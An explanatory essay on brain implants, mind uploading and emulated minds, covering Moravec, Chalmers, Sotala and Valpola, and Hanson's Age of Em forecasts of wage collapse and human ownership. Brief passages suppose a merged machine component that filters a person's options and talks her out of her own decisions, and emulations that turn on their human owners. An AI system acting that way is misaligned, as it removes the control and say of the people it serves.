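Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, says intelligent machines may be a "worthy successor" to humanity. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. Their computers would be on the scale of a reptile's brain from 2000 and a human's between 2030 and 2040. By about 2050, fully automated companies would do the work, and taxes on them would pay everyone a pension. He suggested moving to universal pensions by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

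Biological humans would control these companies by keeping the vote, which robots would not have, and by requiring engineers to build the law into the companies' motives, so that the companies would not want to cheat.

Moravec worried about merging because a person who replaced his body and brain with machinery would have a robot's power without its built-in laws. He proposed letting people improve themselves only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up the vote, the pension and human legal status, take a severance payment and leave Earth. In space these "Exes" would redesign themselves freely, and those who fell behind would probably be food for their neighbours. He thought this might be the usual fate of people who waited too long to convert.

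Moravec expected machines to inherit nearly everything, yet he gave more thought than Kurzweil to how biological humans would stay in charge of what was left. His plan is weak because it leaves them in charge only on Earth. He expected the built-in laws to matter less and less among companies far from human voters, and the space frontier to develop faster than Earth. He imagined the law-abiding companies forming a planetary defence, but it isn't obvious that they would win.

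### How large the machine part would become

Suppose an implant supplies 1 percent of a woman's total mental capacity. Its capacity doubles every year, while her brain's stays the same. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. If a is the starting share, the nonbiological share after t years is

s(t) = a × 2ᵗ / (a × 2ᵗ + 1 − a)

If the starting share a is 0.01, the share reaches half when 2ᵗ is 99, after about 6.6 years, and 99 percent when 2ᵗ is 9,801, after about 13.3 years. Starting at a tenth of a percent adds only 3.3 years to each time. Doubling every two years instead of every year would make all these times twice as long.

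Kurzweil's dates require an implant's capacity to more than double each year. An implant that started at 1 percent of the brain's capacity and doubled yearly would take 26.6 years to reach a million times the brain's capacity. If someone got it in 2035, it would have only about ten times her brain's capacity by 2045. To reach a million times by then, it would have to double every four and a half months. Kurzweil could reply that she would be connecting to data centres that already existed, so her nonbiological share could start far above 1 percent. The connection, rather than the computers, would then be the limit.

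The brain's own capacity is also very uncertain. Kurzweil's essays used 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Znews' *Điều gì xảy ra khi bộ não con người được mở rộng*, a book extract in Vietnamese with a forecast much like his, gives 10¹⁴ or less for reproducing how a brain works. Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale emulation at about 10¹⁹. Computing power that doubled every year would take nearly 17 years to grow from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹.

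### Whether the larger part would be in charge

Even if the machine part of a merged mind did 99 percent of the computation, it might not be in control. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, but it mainly coordinates movement and helps people learn skills. The few people born without one tend to be clumsy and to speak unclearly, but they still have wishes and plans. The machine part might similarly provide a vast range of skills for pursuing what the biological part wants.

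In Moravec's imaginary robots, immensely powerful reasoning modules make the plans, but much simpler conditioning modules set the robot's goals by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. A small component can therefore direct a very large one, provided that engineers design the large one to pursue the goals that the small one sets.

But the cerebellum doesn't propose major decisions, such as a change of career, and a machine part that could reason would. Suppose the woman with the implant can weigh one proposal every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day, or 5,760 a day. If her machine part starts with 1,000 proposals a day and doubles its output yearly, it will pass her limit during the third year. After ten years it will produce about a million a day, and she will be able to consider only one in 178. The machine part will have to decide which ones she sees and how to describe them.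 She will still be able to refuse any of those, but she will have lost most of her say over what her options are.

She could set general rules instead of approving each proposal, though the machine part would then have to interpret the rules. Whether she is in control depends on what happens when the two parts disagree. Suppose she decides that she wants children after all. If the machine part rearranges its plans to suit, she is in control even with 1 percent of the capacity. If it talks her out of it every time, she would not be in control even with 50 percent. Kurzweil's claim that "we" will be doing what the AIs do is true only if the machine part defers to her.

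Whoever runs the computers might also have a say. Torres asks who will own the machines that digital minds run on, and expects the very rich to keep everyone else out. Even someone who gained access could be in a weak position. For example, a woman who rents most of her memory from a company can't easily refuse a price increase.

### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the woman would still be there to benefit. She has two worries, both quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Microchips might not support consciousness at all. Even if they did, people who enhanced themselves radically could end their own lives without knowing it, because "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you". An accountant who upgraded her memory, then her judgement, then her temperament to keep her job might no longer be the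 person doing it.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treated uploading as a bet in his book *Humanity's End* (2010). John Searle had argued that running a program can never amount to thinking. If Searle is right, a person who destroys her brain to upload dies. If he is wrong, she gains a better life, but a society able to upload people could probably also offer a long and healthy life to those who stayed biological. She would therefore be risking her life for an improvement she could do without. The bet looks better to someone who is already dying. Competition from emulated minds could also make it look better by making biological life poorer, but it wouldn't make uploading safer.

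David Chalmers is more hopeful. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he sets out four possibilities for people in a world of superhuman AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He favours integration, and thinks that keeping up would eventually mean giving up the biological brain. He would upload gradually, to remain the same person. In his example, circuits that do exactly the same job replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, then he is the same person at the end as he was at the start.

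A sceptic can answer that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand survives the removal of every grain. Dave could be gone by the end even if there was no single month in which he died. A more practical difficulty is that Chalmers's argument assumes circuits that do what the old neurons did, so it doesn't cover someone who uploads to keep up with AI and wants circuits that do more. Schneider is worried about people in that position.

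Copying a brain all at once is harder to defend. In the Scientific American essay, Kurzweil imagines a scan of himself waking up in a computer, remembering his childhood in Queens and declaring that the technology works. He admits that the original Ray would still exist in his own brain. Elsewhere, Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern that persists while its matter changes, like the shape water makes as it flows round a rock. That explains how he survives the replacement of his atoms, but it doesn't explain which of the two Rays he would be after the scan.

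Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) reports a talk in which Chalmers recommended uploading "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout". He was also fairly relaxed about reconstructing people after death, suggesting that waking each morning is a bit like the start of a new person and that we have always found this good enough. If he is right, uploading could preserve both a person and their influence. On Schneider and Agar's view, that influence would instead pass to a successor, much as Moravec expected, except that the person might not realise it.

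### An extension of the brain, and minds that join

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest that gradual uploading might happen through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. It would work with the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, as closely as the regions of the cortex work with one another.

Their proposal depends on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of the cortex runs variations of one general procedure, which engineers could copy. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, that region developed visual representations. The second is that attention comes from competition between regions, in which each region's interpretation of what is going on influences its neighbours until most regions settle on the same one. An exocortex with enough connections could take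 part. The third is that the brain already moves memories from one area to another, which would let the exocortex gradually take over from an ageing cortex until the person existed mainly in the device.

Sotala and Valpola expect the brain and the exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work together. They concede that regions outside the cortex would need replacing too, and that they have skipped most of the engineering. Neuroscientists also disagreed about whether the cortex uses a single procedure.

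Two people with exocortices could then connect them. The two halves of a brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and cutting these appears to leave two separate minds. Sotala and Valpola infer that adding such connections between two brains would produce one mind with the knowledge of both. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. In their example, an economist joined to a physicist could notice a link between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Brains connected directly would probably have a single focus of attention, while those connected through exocortices might have several at once.

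Joining minds together could affect the balance of influence more than enlarging a single mind. Colleagues in an ordinary company can't be sure of one another's intentions, so they need contracts and supervisors. Joined minds could inspect each other's aims, and one that shared every goal of the group would have no reason to shirk. Separate biological humans would struggle to compete with such a group. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict joining if it gave people such an advantage at work that everyone else felt forced to join too.

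They also see why people might refuse. Joining would expose every secret a person knew, including other people's. An enemy could damage a group by preparing a flawed mind and sending it to join. Two people who joined to promote communism might find, after thinking about it more deeply, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A biological human who joined an emulated mind might also end up approving what it proposed again, because it could think faster than she could.

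### What implants could do by 2026

By November 2026, about 26 people were using Neuralink's implant and 15 had received one from its rival Synchron, according to Forlini. Neither device was on sale in the United States. All of Neuralink's users have severe disabilities. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident. Since January 2024 he has been able to move a cursor by thinking, which lets him play chess and video games and has given him back a good deal of independence. But other people can already do most of this with a mouse, so it doesn't yet help anyone keep up with AI.

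Engineers measure this sort of control in bits per second, based on how quickly and accurately a user selects targets on a screen. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had reached 8, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated the same year that human behaviour, including speech and typing, runs at about 10 bits per second. If that is right, the brain is the bottleneck, and a faster connection could bring a person more information but would not make her decide much faster.

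The number of connections is also far too low for a merger. According to the Znews extract, a merger would need millions to tens of millions at once, and the first Neuralink patient has 1,024 electrodes. A 2006 device cited by Sotala and Valpola had 96. The electrode count therefore doubled about every 5.3 years between the two devices. At that pace it would not reach a million until the 2070s, and reaching a million by 2040 would require doubling about every 19 months. Two devices are very weak evidence of a trend, though, and the field now has much more money. Mint's *From Musk to Meta* reports that yearly venture investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in a decade.

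Arbaugh's implant reads signals from his brain, but Kurzweil's merger would also need an exocortex to send large amounts of information back, including thoughts. Cochlear implants already send signals into the nervous system, and they let many deaf people understand speech with only 16 to 22 electrodes, so the brain can make good use of crude input. Sharing a memory would still be much harder than conveying speech.

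Implants could affect the balance of influence at work well before they improve anyone's thinking. Forlini says a device that helped an employee type faster could also record whether her mind was wandering. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, suggests that employers might nudge a distracted employee back to work if implants could send signals as well as read them. She doubts that the public would tolerate employers punishing workers on such evidence, though people already put up with much other tracking at work.

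## Copying and the fall of human wages

People who moved into software to keep up with AI could also copy themselves, and much of Hanson's 1994 article is about how this would affect wages. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with nothing while she kept her job, her spouse and her paintings. Hanson supposes for simplicity that she doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She therefore agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn.

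Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and one of them thinks a copy of her mind could live acceptably on $30,000. She agrees to a first copy, then to a second for the same reason. If nobody offers to pay for a copy's computer, the copy can borrow the money and repay it from its wages. Each copy lowers the going rate a little, and she keeps agreeing until the rate reaches $30,000. Clients can then hire a copy of her for that much, so they won't pay any other lawyer more for the same work.

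If clients' total spending on contracts stays the same, a market of 1,000 lawyers earning $150,000 each becomes one of 5,000 earning $30,000 each. If 900 of the original lawyers refuse to work for so little, 4,900 of the 5,000 will be copies. Hanson expected this pattern in many trades, with most of the original workers being displaced even as the total number of workers rose.

Most people might refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing lawyers would be enough to bring lawyers' wages down. A single willing lawyer might not be enough, because she would notice that every copy lowered her own pay and might stop early, as a monopolist limits output to keep the price up. With several willing lawyers, each would expect the others to keep making copies even if she stopped, so she would have little reason to stop. Hanson thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to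 make, to control prices. That would work only until another family learned the trade, and high pay would attract newcomers, who could borrow money to train.

He also saw reasons the change would take time. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs largely by working beside colleagues, and even a very fast mind can't hurry that if the colleagues are slow. Copies in a large family would also think alike, which would be a handicap in creative trades but might help in contract law, where a client who had been happy with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

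### What emulated work would cost

Hanson later gave a formula for where wages would settle, which he explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols, the yearly wage for a job is

w = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the computer, T is the yearly cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

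Suppose the computer costs $20,000 a year, and training costs $300,000 and stays useful for ten years, so T is $30,000 a year. Leaving e aside, a single emulation has to earn $50,000 a year. If 1,000 copies share the training cost, training adds only $30 to what each must earn. A biological lawyer has to recover the full cost of law school from one career.

The premium e is necessary because training is a risky investment. If a second family trained for the job and both then cut their prices to the cost of the computer, neither would recover what it spent on training. A rival will therefore enter only if it expects pay to stay somewhat above the computer's cost.

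The formula leaves out anything the worker wants beyond staying switched on. In the 1994 version, wages fall until they reach the lowest amount that the most willing lawyer will accept. The later formula assumes that competition has already selected people who ask for almost nothing beyond being kept running. Hanson expected most workers to be copies that worked for eight hours and then ended, since a copy that rests for the other sixteen hours needs three times as much computing per hour worked.

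A faster emulation needs proportionally more computing, so speed alone wouldn't make a contract cheaper. But a biological lawyer would have to match the emulation's price per contract, however long she took over it, and her food and rent wouldn't get cheaper just because computers did. If the computer running the emulation initially cost a hundred times her salary and its price halved every two years, she would be cheaper for about thirteen years. Six years after that, the computer would cost an eighth of her salary.

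Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage could keep pay up, but that places with one would lose business to places without one. The higher the minimum, the more an employer could save by running hidden copies, so he thought enforcement might have to be draconian.

### Why wages would rise before they fell

For two centuries, machines have mostly raised wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he wrote a few years after the *Extropy* article, tried to reconcile this record with the lawyer's fate. His simplest model of the economy is

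Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is total output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, which consists of human labour H and the labour U of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent.

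As long as intelligent machines are too expensive to buy, U is zero. Cheaper computers increase M and therefore output, and the human wage, αY/H, rises with output per person. The United States may still be at this stage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of national income fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. It still estimates that further automation would raise the average wage, though it could lower wages in some sectors.

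The second stage begins when renting a machine that can replace a worker costs no more than her wage. Investors then buy such machines for as long as doing so is profitable, and no employer will pay a person more than the machine's rent. As computers get cheaper, the rent falls, and so does her wage.

Growth also accelerates, because labour no longer has to wait for people to grow up. In the first stage, output grows each year by

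g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is now the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and c the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes c about 0.35. The result is 4.3 percent growth, so output doubles every 16 years.

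In the second stage, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do. Its exponent joins theirs, and the human population drops out of the formula:

g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

With the same numbers, output now grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Human wages, which had been rising by about 2.8 percent a year (output growth minus population growth), now halve every two years. An accountant earning $80,000 a year would earn $2,500 ten years later.

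If people insist on human service for some things, labour still has its own exponent. Hanson tried 0.05 and moved the remaining 0.20 to the machines. Output then doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it, by nearly 30 percent a year. But if labour's exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, wages would first drop by 80 percent and then take between five and six years to recover.

Hanson then made the change gradual by ranking jobs according to how much better people are at them than computers, with computers taking over from the bottom up. In his example, people's advantage is three times greater in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, computers could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. By his equations, human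 wages would fall by about a quarter in that time, while output per person more than doubled.

Hanson chose cautious assumptions about growth and has since described much faster change. The world economy may double every few weeks, according to the publisher's account of his book *The Age of Em*. In the summary of his talk in *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), he still expects emulations to live near subsistence and thinks the transition could take less than a decade once it starts.

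### Comparative advantage

A comparative advantage guarantees that a worker can gain from trade, but not that she can live on her pay. She has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other things to do it than anyone else would. Commentators often argue that people would keep such an advantage in some kind of work even if machines were better at everything.

Suppose an emulation can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 customer queries a day, while a biological human can draft one contract or answer ten queries. To draft a contract, the human gives up ten queries and the emulation gives up only two, so the human has a comparative advantage in queries. If an emulation costs $4 a day to run and anyone can run another, competition brings the price of a contract down to 20 cents and that of a query to 10 cents. The human can earn $1 a day answering ten queries. Trade leaves her much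 better off, because $1 buys five contracts and she could have drafted only one herself. But if food and a room together cost $15 a day, she doesn't earn enough to live on.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why the machines' costs would set the price. In the standard textbook example, two countries specialise and both do well, but a large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. Emulations would come to resemble that large country because people could always run more of them. If only a handful existed, they would all draft contracts, leaving humans to answer queries, and a query could cost whatever customers were willing to pay a human. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages well only while machines are scarce.

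The faster people can make more machines, the sooner machines would stop being scarce. A reader commenting on *What about the horses?* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. No economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer horses than before the car.

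### Whether people could fall back on the old economy

The woman earning $1 a day might do better to stop trading with emulations and grow her own food. Restrepo builds an argument on this possibility, using a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any work a person can. The model doesn't depend on how the machines do the work, so it covers emulated minds as well as trained AI.

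Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is true of producing energy or food. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all such work, though people may still work alongside them. He agrees with Hanson that nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to replace her with computing. Labour's share therefore shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

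But in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and earn what they used to earn. Because they always have this option, they must earn at least as much by staying. The guarantee covers workers as a whole, so someone whose particular skill had become cheap to replace could still earn much less than before.

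Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a much worse result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, once machines can do everything, wages fall to what the same amount of capital would earn by doing the work. With the values they chose, a worker's wage falls 64 percent, from about 1.4 to 0.5.

The two models give different results because Restrepo's economy before AGI uses only labour, while Korinek and Suh's workers also use machinery. To return to their old way of producing, those workers would have to rent the machinery at its new price. Each used to produce output worth about 2.1 with 4.6 units of capital. When machines no longer need workers, the return on each unit rises from about 0.16 to 0.5, so renting the old equipment would cost 2.3, more than the worker's entire former output. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if other finite resources are scarce, because people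 in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

Land may be one of these resources. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) imagines machines covering so much land with computers that people can't afford food on their wages. When human wages fell below subsistence in the past, people died and the survivors' pay recovered. Machines would prevent that recovery, since they would go on working for the price of their energy.

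Barnett expects faster innovation to keep wages up at first, perhaps for many years. He doesn't think this can last, because even 1 percent productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

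### When cheap labour lowers wages

Hanson's lawyer example covers only one trade. If only lawyers multiply, contracts get cheap and lawyers get poor. But if every trade expands at once, each has richer customers as well as more competitors. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Philip Trammell argues that people often mistakenly apply to a whole economy what is true of one line of work.

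The effect on wages across the economy depends on whether output doubles when labour and capital both double. If it does, Trammell finds that perfect replacements for human workers could raise or lower wages. If output less than doubles, because land or minerals are scarce, wages fall. Natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so he thinks it reasonable to ignore this scarcity in economies not too different from ours. Korinek and Suh's simulations suggest that even modest scarcity matters eventually. When they give minerals a 10 percent share of output, wages peak after about ten years, even though people never run out of tasks that machines can't do.

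Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage. A robot is capital that replaces workers, while a lorry is capital that helps both workers and robots. If robots become cheap compared with lorries, each worker has more competitors for the same number of lorries. In Trammell's example, if capital such as lorries receives a third of income, a robot that takes an eighth as much capital to build halves the wage. But if robots are expensive to build, most of the extra output they make possible goes into more lorries, and wages rise.

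Hanson's model contains both causes of low wages. First, its exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labour, computers and all other capital raises output by only 71 percent. Hanson introduced this shortfall to keep growth steady. It makes his growth figures conservative, but it also makes his wage forecast bleaker. Second, computers in the model get cheaper every year, while factories and education do not. Wages would fall for this reason even without the shortfall, but more slowly.

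The outcome may therefore depend on whether cheap minds would make everything else cheap too. Barnett thinks machine workers would help people build infrastructure faster, but that computers would still be much easier to multiply than, for example, the American railway network. If he is right, wages could fall sharply while construction caught up. Hanson's forecast of a lasting fall depends on the gap between computers and other infrastructure continuing to widen, which is much less certain than the lawyer's story makes it seem.

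Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's model. They hold one parameter fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and holding a different one fixed would give an entirely different wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice, so the 64 percent fall is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Work that people might keep

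All these results assume that machines can do everything, but Korinek and Suh also consider what happens when machines can't. They divide jobs into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs for each. If the hardest tasks are hard enough, wages depend on how fast automation crowds people into fewer tasks compared with how fast investment in machinery makes those tasks more valuable. The table gives the simulated results.

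| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks a year | rise steadily, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | every task within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | every task within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst | many tasks at once, with a long tail of hard ones | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

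Hanson's ranking of jobs led to a similar conclusion. Wages could keep rising if people's advantage over computers grew without limit towards the top of the ranking. A working brain emulation would rule out an unlimited advantage in anything that depends on skill, because a finite program could then do everything a brain can.

Customers might still want a biological human. Hanson told io9 that the rich might keep human servants as status symbols. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing. But Korinek and Suh give two reasons why these jobs might not stay reserved for people. People may find it hard to defend a biased human judge once a machine has been shown to be fairer. A robot priest might also pass for a human one, perhaps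 by making a few deliberate mistakes.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is as strong as people think. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. In his model, enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch, so the cost of that computing caps the therapist's pay, while in Hanson's 5 percent example, customers won't accept a machine at any price, and human pay rises with the economy. Emulations would test this preference more than other AI would, because a patient who wants to talk to someone who has been through a divorce could talk to an emulation that remembers one.

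A government could also keep work for people by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the pace of automation that maximises wage growth departs from their baseline AGI scenario in year 14, and wages then grow instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

Physical work currently looks safer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's analysis using Moravec's observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take a lot of computing. If physical bottleneck tasks need enough computing, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a significant share of income. Physical work would be less protected from emulations. An emulated plumber would already include the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving, and would need roughly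 as much computing as an emulated lawyer. People's remaining advantage would come from robot bodies being expensive or clumsy.

The need to check machines' work is another possible bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees with Restrepo about what limits growth, arguing that machine labour without enough human verification produces work that only looks valuable and damages the economy. If so, good human checkers would stay in demand alongside today's AI. But an emulated auditor could also check work, so the cost of verification would fall along with other wages unless clients or the law required a biological auditor.

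Even if people eventually lost most of this work, a slow change would give them time to save or retrain. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. When computing is scarce, machines take over gradually, and total wages rise along the way. When computing is plentiful and progress is limited by knowledge of how to automate tasks, each discovery can suddenly cut someone's pay. Emulation would supply that knowledge for nearly every task at once, so the pace of the transition would depend on how much computing was available. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. At 10¹⁹ per mind, the figure from Zanichelli and colleagues, that capacity could run about 1,000 emulated people at normal speed, too few to lower wages in more than a few small trades. If emulation arrived after several more decades of growth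 in computing, employers could run millions almost immediately. Hanson warned in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the change more sudden, and advised people to start saving.

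## Whether owning wealth keeps humans influential

Hanson advised people to save because he expected emulated minds to raise the world's total wealth even as they lowered wages. A person who owned a little of everything could then gain more from the growth in wealth than she lost in wages, so she "could stop working, yet get richer and richer," as Hanson wrote in 1994.

A human investor would receive money through the loans that pay for the computers running copies of emulated minds. She would need shares in the lenders, and repayments would have to take a large part of what the copies earned. Hanson thought this could work if the law let lenders protect themselves. They might refuse credit to a whole family of copies after one deliberately defaulted, or lend only to the family as a unit.

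His example also assumed that most people would divide their wealth among land, shares and the ability to work in similar proportions, which they don't today. A 30-year-old nurse who earns $60,000 a year and has $40,000 in shares can expect 35 more years of pay, worth about $1.1 million today when discounted at 4 percent a year. Her shares make up less than 4 percent of her wealth, and the rest is future pay, which emulation threatens.

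If her wages disappeared, her savings would keep growing only if they started above

S = c / r

where c is her yearly spending and r is the yearly return. Suppose she spends $40,000 and her shares grow by 45 percent a year, like the economy in Hanson's cautious model. S is then about $89,000. Her $40,000 would run out in about 16 months, while a colleague with $100,000 could live equally well and get steadily richer. If the economy and her shares doubled every month, S would be less than $5,000 and both of them would get rich. At a return of 5 percent, S would be $800,000 and both would soon be broke. The inputs are illustrative, but at any rate of return there is some such cut-off, and people with fairly similar savings could end up on opposite sides of it.

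Hanson suggested that people like the nurse could sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. Purdue University ran a similar program from 2016 to 2022, in which investors paid students' tuition in return for part of their later income. The nurse would have to sell early, because nobody will pay much for her future wages once they expect those wages to disappear. Hanson also worried that tax laws encourage people to put their savings into a house, and that those who failed to diversify would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In an interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he said that everyone should have assets or insurance before the change, which might take only five years once it began. He said all humans would have to retire quickly but would "collectively" be rich.

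The World Inequality Report of 2022 estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, Hanson expects copying emulated minds to remove most of the extra pay that skilled workers get, which would make wages more equal, "although not necessarily" wealth. A person's wealth would then matter far more than her skills.

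Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Hanson at George Mason University, summed up the forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus expected them to hold wages near subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that capital would get the plenty and labour the subsistence. That describes the nurse better, and she would be worse off than the robots because her food costs more than their electricity. Barnett points out that people can live well on very low wages if they also get dividends, welfare or charity. Without dividends, she would depend on welfare or charity. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his bleaker view that biological humans might lead "poor and meager lives" if many machine minds competed.

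### Rich, or in charge

Even humans who did own capital might have little say. In the introduction to *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes biological humans living far from the cities of emulated minds, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement" on their investments. He compares them to the foragers and subsistence farmers whom industry pushed to the margins.

Caplan found this comparison bizarre. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. He argued that biological humans in Hanson's scenario would likewise be a small minority and do little of the work, but would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Emulated minds would dominate them no more than a company's workers dominate its shareholders.

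In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson explained that he had borrowed his language from people at his talks who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He agreed that humans could "for a while" own most of the new economy and decide how to spend its spare resources. Caplan answered that such complaints were silly, since nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders just because they don't assemble cars.

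Hanson and Caplan agree about who would own what, at least early on, but they disagree more about how much control ownership would bring. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson asked a reader to consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies today.

In Hanson's scenario, the typical emulated mind runs at about 1,000 times human speed. If a human owner took one day to consider a proposal, her emulated managers would have the equivalent of nearly three years to prepare for her answer. A General Motors shareholder who distrusts the directors can hire an analyst who thinks as fast as they do, but only other emulated minds could check these managers' work in time. The owner could still dismiss her managers if a court enforced her vote, but she would have to choose their replacements from among other emulated minds and rely largely on such minds for advice.

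*Ascended Economy* describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, its staff with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement raises profits. People are then involved only as customers and perhaps as shareholders, until an investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner. Human owners could have good financial reasons to allow every step, including selling to the fund if it offered a high price.

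Owners would also direct less of the economy than a figure like 90 percent suggests. Hanson told another of Caplan's readers that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to survive, which for emulated minds includes computers, energy and cooling. The owners would decide how to use the rest.

Much of the disagreement between Caplan and Hanson about who would be in charge is about whether emulated minds could own property. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan says humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as the emulations are "psychologically robot-like", and he expects employers to pick humble workaholics to copy. If the emulations were more like ordinary people, he thinks they would probably turn on their owners. He also believes that emulations would be slaves. According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan holds that they would own nothing,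 so humans would keep 100 percent of the wealth indefinitely. Hanson estimates that the human share of income would slowly fall. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson traces Caplan's view to his belief that most people, and therefore their courts, wouldn't see emulations as human.

### How a majority holding could shrink

If they could, humans might lose their majority without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth, and each time the holdings of emulated minds double, human holdings complete only nine-tenths of a doubling. After n doublings, the ratio of human wealth H to emulated wealth E is

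H/E = 9 × 2^(−0.1n)

The two shares are equal when 2^(0.1n) is 9, which happens after about 32 doublings. At one doubling a month, that takes less than three years. These inputs are illustrative, and neither Hanson nor Caplan proposed them. The table gives the time until the shares are equal for other gaps in growth.

| How much more slowly human wealth grows | Doublings | At one doubling a month | At one doubling every 18 months |
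|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 16 | 1.3 years | 24 years |
| 10 percent | 32 | 2.6 years | 48 years |
| 5 percent | 63 | 5.3 years | 95 years |
| 1 percent | 317 | 26 years | 475 years |
| no gap | never | never | never |

The pace of growth matters as much as the size of the gap. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate even a 10 percent gap would take about 475 years to have the same effect.

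Hanson expects the era of emulated minds to last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it. With a 10 percent gap, humans would still own about 63 percent after 24 monthly doublings, so on his timetable they could keep their majority throughout the period his book describes. He doesn't claim to know what would happen to that majority afterwards.

Humans could also get much richer while their share fell. By the time the shares were equal, human holdings would have grown nearly 400 million-fold. Caplan would probably take this as evidence against monthly doubling, to which he gives odds of at most one in a million. But even at slower rates, humans could live more comfortably as their share fell. A falling share hurts most where people compete for things in fixed supply, such as a stretch of coast or the attention of a government that both sides are lobbying.

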